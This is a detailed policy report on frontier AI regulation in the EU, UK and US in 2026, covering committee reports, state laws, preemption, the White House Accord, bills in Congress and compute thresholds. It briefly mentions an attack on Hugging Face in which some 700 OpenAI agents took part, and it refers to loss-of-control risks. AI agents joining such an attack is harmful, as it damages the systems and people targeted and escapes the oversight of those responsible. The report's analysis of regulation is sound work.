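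According to Mondaq's briefing, further requests and evaluations are likely. Evaluating a frontier model takes specialists, and the AI Office has a small staff. In 2025 the Commission put the office's total staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and businesses that build on other companies' models. These channels could matter a good deal to a small regulator, since complaints from insiders or customers can show it where to look.

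In Mätzler's experience, the office had been "very cooperative" until August. The requests then legally obliged companies to answer, but the office still relies on what the companies tell it. The Act will face a harder test when the AI Office doubts an answer about a frontier model and has to investigate for itself.

### The UK's promised bill

Britain, by contrast, started without a dedicated AI regulator or a new law. In 2023 the Conservative government decided to leave AI to existing regulators, each within its own sector. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a briefing by lawyers, recalls that the government wanted flexibility and room for innovation. The lawyers had warned at the time that some issues might not be covered by any regulator.

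MPs began to doubt the approach within about a year. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved too weak, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Before that summer's election, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won, and the King's Speech in July, which sets out the government's programme, mentioned such legislation but did not name a bill.

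In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a law the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The bill did not appear, and by June 2025 The Guardian was reporting that ministers had delayed it by at least a year in favour of a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright.

A year later there was still no bill. On 4 June a peer complained in the Lords that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July Andy Burnham's new administration abolished the science and technology department, which had been responsible for the policy. Ministers have faced pressure to explain what would happen to its strategy and funding (Saran, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works from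 the Cabinet Office. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan nine days later to ask about the government's approach. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied sending Cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This wording does not rule out a bill, but it is much weaker than the manifesto's.

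MPs and peers outside the government have instead introduced private members' bills on AI, which seldom become law without government support. One, from Lord Holmes, proposed a single AI regulator. The latest is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

### AISI's legal position

AISI has no legal powers and depends on developers' cooperation. According to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a parliamentary press release carried by Wired-Gov, Britain's regulators cannot make up for this because they have no power to test an AI system before its release or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks. Existing laws mostly apply to AI once someone uses it, and they place more responsibility on the user than on the designer.

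The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that under this arrangement AISI cannot count on access to a new model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when its assessment of a model differs from the company's. Access was already a problem in 2024, when the science committee found that some developers had not given the institute their models to test before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The lack of guaranteed action is arguably the most serious of the three, because AISI could conclude that a model is dangerous and be unable to stop the company from releasing it.

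### The minister's speech and the cyber bill

Narayan set out the government's plans in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists them. The government would extend two pilots that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. It would look at how to identify and report near misses, and work out with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. It would support AI verification, or ways of checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. It would also "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against risks from AI, including loss of control.

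Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He also told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no British law requires them to follow that advice. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said that even incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack.

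Her worry came from the nature of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about organisations under attack. The bill updates 2018 regulations that protect essential services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water. It would add data centres and require the companies it covers to report significant incidents within 24 hours. In a Lords debate on 14 July, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the government defended the narrow scope of the existing regulations, saying "We regulate only where we must".

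Peers tried to widen the bill. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments (12, 85 and 86) to give AISI statutory powers. A second law firm's briefing on Mondaq traces them to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which some 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience, because the bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors and leaves out much of the economy. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or was used as a weapon. The government has rejected a single regulator. It also resisted the kill switch, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

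It then tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, argues that a new government clause from the same period would go much further. She writes that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based, and that the government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and punish it for refusing.

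If Smith is right, the government was taking a kind of power over developers that Polo had found missing two weeks earlier. Both descriptions may be fair, because a clause can grant ministers broad powers and leave the extent of their use to later regulations. Smith objects to this approach. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial changes, so Parliament had little time to examine it. The clause also reaches developers only through their customers in essential services, so it could miss a dangerous model that no hospital or power company uses.

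The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent, and until then AISI's legal position remains as it was in 2024.

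### What the parliamentary committees want

The business committee opened its inquiry on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from AISI and senior officials last. The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each developer sets its own safety thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them.

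It published its report on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. The state has no legal power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment are insufficient.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before they release a high-risk system.
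6. They do not have to report incidents or near misses.
7. The state cannot restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a model's weights.
9. Liability is unclear, and people who suffer harm lack good routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The first gap affects all the others. The committee wants ministers, not company executives, to decide how much risk is too much, because ministers answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee argues that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and who acts when a company breaches them.

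The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence, and a material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The proposal goes well beyond disclosure and comes close to licensing for the systems it covers.

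The committee and Lord Tarassenko disagree here, since his amendments would give powers to AISI itself. His approach is quicker because the institute already exists and has the expertise. But developers currently show AISI their unreleased models and discuss problems with it partly because it cannot punish them. If it had enforcement powers, some companies might tell it only what the law required. A separate regulator would avoid this problem, but it would need its own technical staff or have to rely on AISI's.

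The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for an AI bill and a new regulator on 14 September, after an inquiry of more than a year. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), starts from different concerns, including sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition in public places, and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee also objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. It wants to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to their risk, an approach closer to the EU's Act as a whole than to the Act's rules for frontier models. Both committees want a statute and a regulator, but a bill that satisfied one could leave out most of what the other asked for.

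### The case for waiting

Opponents of early legislation worry most about access to models. Smith notes that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own, so its businesses and cyber defenders depend on American and Chinese models. She cites GovAI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures support her less than she suggests, because Britain has no frontier AI law and something else must have caused the delays there. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, and the AI Act is one of several European laws that could account for the difference.

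A better argument for waiting is that companies based in the US and China, beyond the UK's legal reach, develop most of the leading models, as the business committee itself concedes. Britain could attach duties to selling in its market, as the EU does, but its market is much smaller, so a developer that disliked the terms could more easily leave. That is a reason to keep British rules close to those of the EU or California, so that complying with them costs a company little extra. The committee also wants the UK to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards an international convention, without delaying domestic law.

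The committee's economic case for regulation is that people will not adopt AI they don't trust. From OECD estimates of productivity growth, the committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this figure doesn't show how much of the gain depends on regulation. The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence for acting, since they happened while the companies were policing themselves.

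Delay also matters in Britain because legislation there is slow. The cyber bill has been in development for more than five years, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026), and a Lords committee said in November that it still fell short of what the country needs. If a frontier AI bill took as long, starting today, it would arrive in the 2030s. By convention, the government has two months to answer a select committee, so its response to the ten gaps is due in mid-January 2027.

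## Where the law stands in the United States

In the United States, only California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. The White House has relied on executive orders, which direct federal agencies, and on a voluntary agreement with six companies. Congress has a growing number of drafts and bills but has passed none of them, and much of the debate there is about whether a federal law should replace the state laws.

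| Instrument | Origin | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California; state senator Scott Wiener | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York; Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Law, signed in July 2026 |
| Order of June 2026 | President Trump | Executive order; companies take part voluntarily |
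| White House Accord | President Trump and six companies | Voluntary pledge |
| Great American AI Act | Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Discussion draft of June 2026, later split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte and Trahan | Bill, in a House committee |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Proposed rewrite, without Obernolte so far |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft |
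| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Bill, newly introduced in the Senate |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Private draft that the company is showing to lawmakers |

### From California's veto to Illinois' audits

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

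Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it should have considered whether people were using a model in a risky setting.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and some outside checks, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. The new law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not ban unreasonably risky releases, and it has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audit. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. SB 53 still uses the size of the training run to determine which models it covers, which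 suggests that how much the earlier bill required of developers had bothered him at least as much as how it chose which models to cover.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's text and signed it in December 2025. The main differences are that developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience overseeing large companies.

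Illinois has brought back the requirement for an outside auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a wave of state laws on transparency plans and incident reports, and names only Illinois as requiring safety audits. California has since moved in the same direction, with new laws this autumn that create a process for validating AI auditors.

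Developers generally offer the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in practice set the rule for the whole country. Three state laws therefore matter a great deal to companies, and to a White House that wants as few rules as possible.

It is also why the administration intervened in Utah, where Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286, in 2026. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

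### The campaign against state laws

Preemption is the rule by which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. It follows from the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme. To preempt a state law, Congress has to pass a statute or an agency has to act under powers that a statute gives it, so a president can't preempt a state law just by disapproving of it.

Republicans in Congress made the first serious attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off certain federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

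In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, voted to seek comment on a policy statement arguing that federal law already preempts some state AI laws by implication. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, maintains that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state AI laws. As of late November, it was unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

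The pressure may have worked in Colorado, though. In 2024 the state passed a broad AI law aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had decided the case, with a milder law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". California, New York and Illinois have kept their frontier laws, but a smaller state may not want to pay for a lawsuit against the federal government.

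### The White House's own approach

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest thing to a federal rule for frontier models. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold California later adopted, and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That July he published an AI Action Plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The three orders that came with it dealt with ideologically neutral models for federal agencies, data centres and exports, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

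In June 2026 the administration partly reversed course. Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before public release, apparently in response to the newest models' cybersecurity capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called this an important step. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, added that "democratic institutions" should continue to develop safety frameworks, which seems to be an indirect request for legislation.

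Describing cooperation under the June order as voluntary needs some qualification. Within two weeks of the order, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, and it could not restore access until 1 July. The suspension gives companies a reason to cooperate that the order does not mention.

On 29 September came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump signed with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on that list. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

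1. Internal controls that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, both in training and once a model is in use, and that stop models from breaking into systems they should not reach.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes them when they don't.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls and the monitoring operate properly.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

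The structure is sensible and resembles how a bank handles financial risk, but the layers depend on each other and the company builds all four. The accord doesn't specify when any of this should become law, only that legislation may make sense "over time". The signatories also promise to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

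President Biden had brokered voluntary commitments with a similar set of companies in 2023. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thinks such pledges cannot work. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he told a technology summit in October there was "too much profit motive" and "too much of a collective action problem". Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its pledge to pause.

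The administration has since given the accord some machinery. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which is also investigating AI developers.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
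- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's first official meeting, on 15 October. The group adopted a charter that gives it until about mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but discussed no new laws or rules. That week the four leaders had told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The force can demand prompt reports this way, but an agency with its own powers would have to impose any legal consequences.

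On 3 December, members of the force met the signatories and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. CNA (2026) lists these dates, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will "aim to" have their independent board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

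The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses these dates faces no penalty. But the dates make a failure easier to see than it was under a general promise to be audited one day, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell how good the auditor is.

### The bills in Congress

The current round of federal legislation began as a trade. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, wanted a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, and spent months looking for a Democrat to support one. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, in exchange for nationwide safety duties. The Institute for Law & AI (2026) writes that the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model prompted her to act.

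Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. The draft would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to audits. Developers that don't comply would face civil penalties and court orders. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as raising the leading state laws to nationwide standards.

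The draft would also have written CAISI, the federal testing body, into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, about ten times its current budget. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* gives that figure for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have needed to appropriate the money separately.

A single bill this broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. Eleven bills containing most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" at a conference that month.

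The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organisations. It would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a model. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee sharing jurisdiction. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a package combining the separate bills.

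Instead, the partnership came under strain. On 19 November Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues note that the bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte started this process to get federal preemption of state laws, and the new text contains much less of it. He has not signed on, although Trahan says they are still talking.

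Two more proposals appeared at the start of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them with Trahan's revision and find a common design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run an evaluation regime for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much the government decides for itself:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations to check developers.
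- The MONITOR Act, Schiff's bill, would set up a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before it releases a model. It also relies on independent organisations for the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer of Virginia, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to standards that the government writes. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

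Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and it is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, thanks to Maloy. Its weak point is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven. (Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a different SAFE AI Act in July, based on testing led by NIST.)

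Schiff had set out the idea behind his bill in his newsletter in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he welcomed the companies' suggestion of independent monitors inside their offices and argued that a law should require every developer to have them, including those that had not volunteered.

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. The bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, and only if a federal judge agreed. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety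 Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model.

The last two conditions seem connected to what happened to Anthropic in June. They may still be good policy, since a judge can restrain an administration that uses safety as a pretext. But they also make the power slow to use, and Anthropic, which drafted them, is one of the companies it would apply to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

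The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has drafted another bill, on catastrophic risks, with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

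### One national rule or stricter state laws

A federal law can limit state requirements in two main ways, by setting a ceiling that states may not exceed or a floor that they may exceed but not fall below. The proposals in Congress have moved from a ceiling towards a floor within six months.

The June draft came close to setting a federal ceiling on state AI regulation. It would have barred states from regulating how developers build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would have survived. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the language could preempt all three state frontier laws.

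The original FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had disliked the June draft but praised the bill's narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. However, those three areas make up most of what California, New York and Illinois regulate, so the practical difference for frontier developers could be small. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws in the same areas. In June the company had written that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law", which is consistent with its draft only if the draft is considered strong.

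Trahan's revision, by contrast, calls for "floor preemption", and neither the SAFE AI Act nor the MONITOR Act would displace stronger state laws.

The usual argument for a single federal rule is that differing state laws are costly. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the FRONTIER Act, warned in June against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

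Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. The frontier laws are not much of a patchwork, since only three states have them, New York's and California's are similar, and they apply mainly to a few very rich companies.

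A better argument for a national rule is that states are badly placed to do some of the regulating. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous everywhere, and the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to test for that ability, while state officials mostly have to rely on what developers tell them. This supports giving the federal government the main role, but it doesn't show that states should be barred from adding rules of their own.

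Opponents of preemption point to Congress's record. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in response to the June draft that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled. The president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to limits on states' power to protect workers. In a letter that Fiefia also signed, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use a preemption provision to challenge state laws generally in court. Opposition also comes from Republicans such as Chip Roy, a very conservative Texan, who called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

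Their argument is especially strong for frontier AI because the technology changes faster than Congress usually legislates. New York added faster reporting to California's approach within months, and Illinois added audits soon after. If federal law had set a ceiling, each improvement would have needed an act of Congress.

A federal floor avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which state laws exceed it. Suppose a federal law required incident reports within 48 hours and an audit every two years, while a state required reports within 72 hours and an audit every year. The state law would be weaker on reporting and stricter on audits. If courts compare the laws clause by clause, developers may have to follow a mixture of the two, while comparing them as a whole would require a judge to weigh audits against deadlines. Companies would also still face different rules in different states,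 which they wanted a federal law to end.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

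From January, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get a hearing. That makes a federal limit on state laws much less likely, since Democrats have resisted it. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and now proposes federal safety standards, independent verification and fines. As of October, the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

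After the elections, Trump can still veto whatever Congress sends him, and he has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On the current count, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Before a bill reaches Trump, it normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which means at least four Republicans. Any law passed before 2029 will therefore probably need either Trump's agreement or much more Republican support than Maloy's backing of one draft.

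States have fewer of these obstacles. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia will enter the Utah Senate, the chamber where his bill died.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will expire, including the original FRONTIER Act and the month-old MONITOR Act. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect two days earlier, on 1 January.

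## Which companies and models are covered

The three state laws apply only to developers of very large models, and most of their duties apply only to those that also have a large income. The EU's rules apply based on the model alone, and their compute threshold is a tenth of the states'.

| Instrument | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk; the Commission can also designate a model | None |
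| SB 53, California (law) | More than 10^26 operations | For most duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| RAISE Act, New York (law, effective January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California |
| SB 315, Illinois (law, effective January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California |
| Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 (proposal) | "Very large models" | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |

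The last row describes the framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts summarise it.

The EU also has a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must then meet the basic duties on documentation and copyright. A weather model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP can still fall outside the rules because it does only one job.

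A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most capable. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) mentions benchmark results and scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training) as possible evidence. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (weights) and the quality or size of the training data.

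California's regulators have no such discretion. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), however dangerous it is. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It also includes integer operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly identical definitions. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

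### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" ones count here. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the training compute is:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

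The model is well above the EU's compute threshold, so the company has the full set of duties for systemic risk unless the Commission accepts its objections. California's SB 53 doesn't apply, because the model was trained with less than a quarter of the compute that the law requires. The EU's guidelines allow an error of 30% in the compute estimate, which makes no difference for this model but could for one estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

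If the company's next model has 500 billion active parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens, training will take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds. If the company and its affiliates had revenue of $80 million last year, it is a "frontier developer" under SB 53 but not a "large" one. It must publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to write a safety framework or publish risk assessments. Under the AI Act, it has the same systemic-risk obligations as a company with higher revenue.

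Such a company would need a lot of money from investors. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, so a run twelve times as large would cost hundreds of millions at those prices. Some investors do put that much into AI companies with little to sell, so a real company could fall into the gap in the state laws.

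The first version of New York's RAISE Act avoided this gap. It counted a developer as large if the developer had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models, according to JD Supra. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The change makes compliance simpler for companies but excludes a well-funded laboratory that has no product. Anthropic's proposal would cover such a laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

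The revenue tests also differ in what they count. California's includes all of a company's revenue, so a carmaker that trained a frontier model would be a large developer even if it earned nothing from AI. Anthropic's test would not count the carmaker's income from outside AI.

### Why compute is a weakening measure

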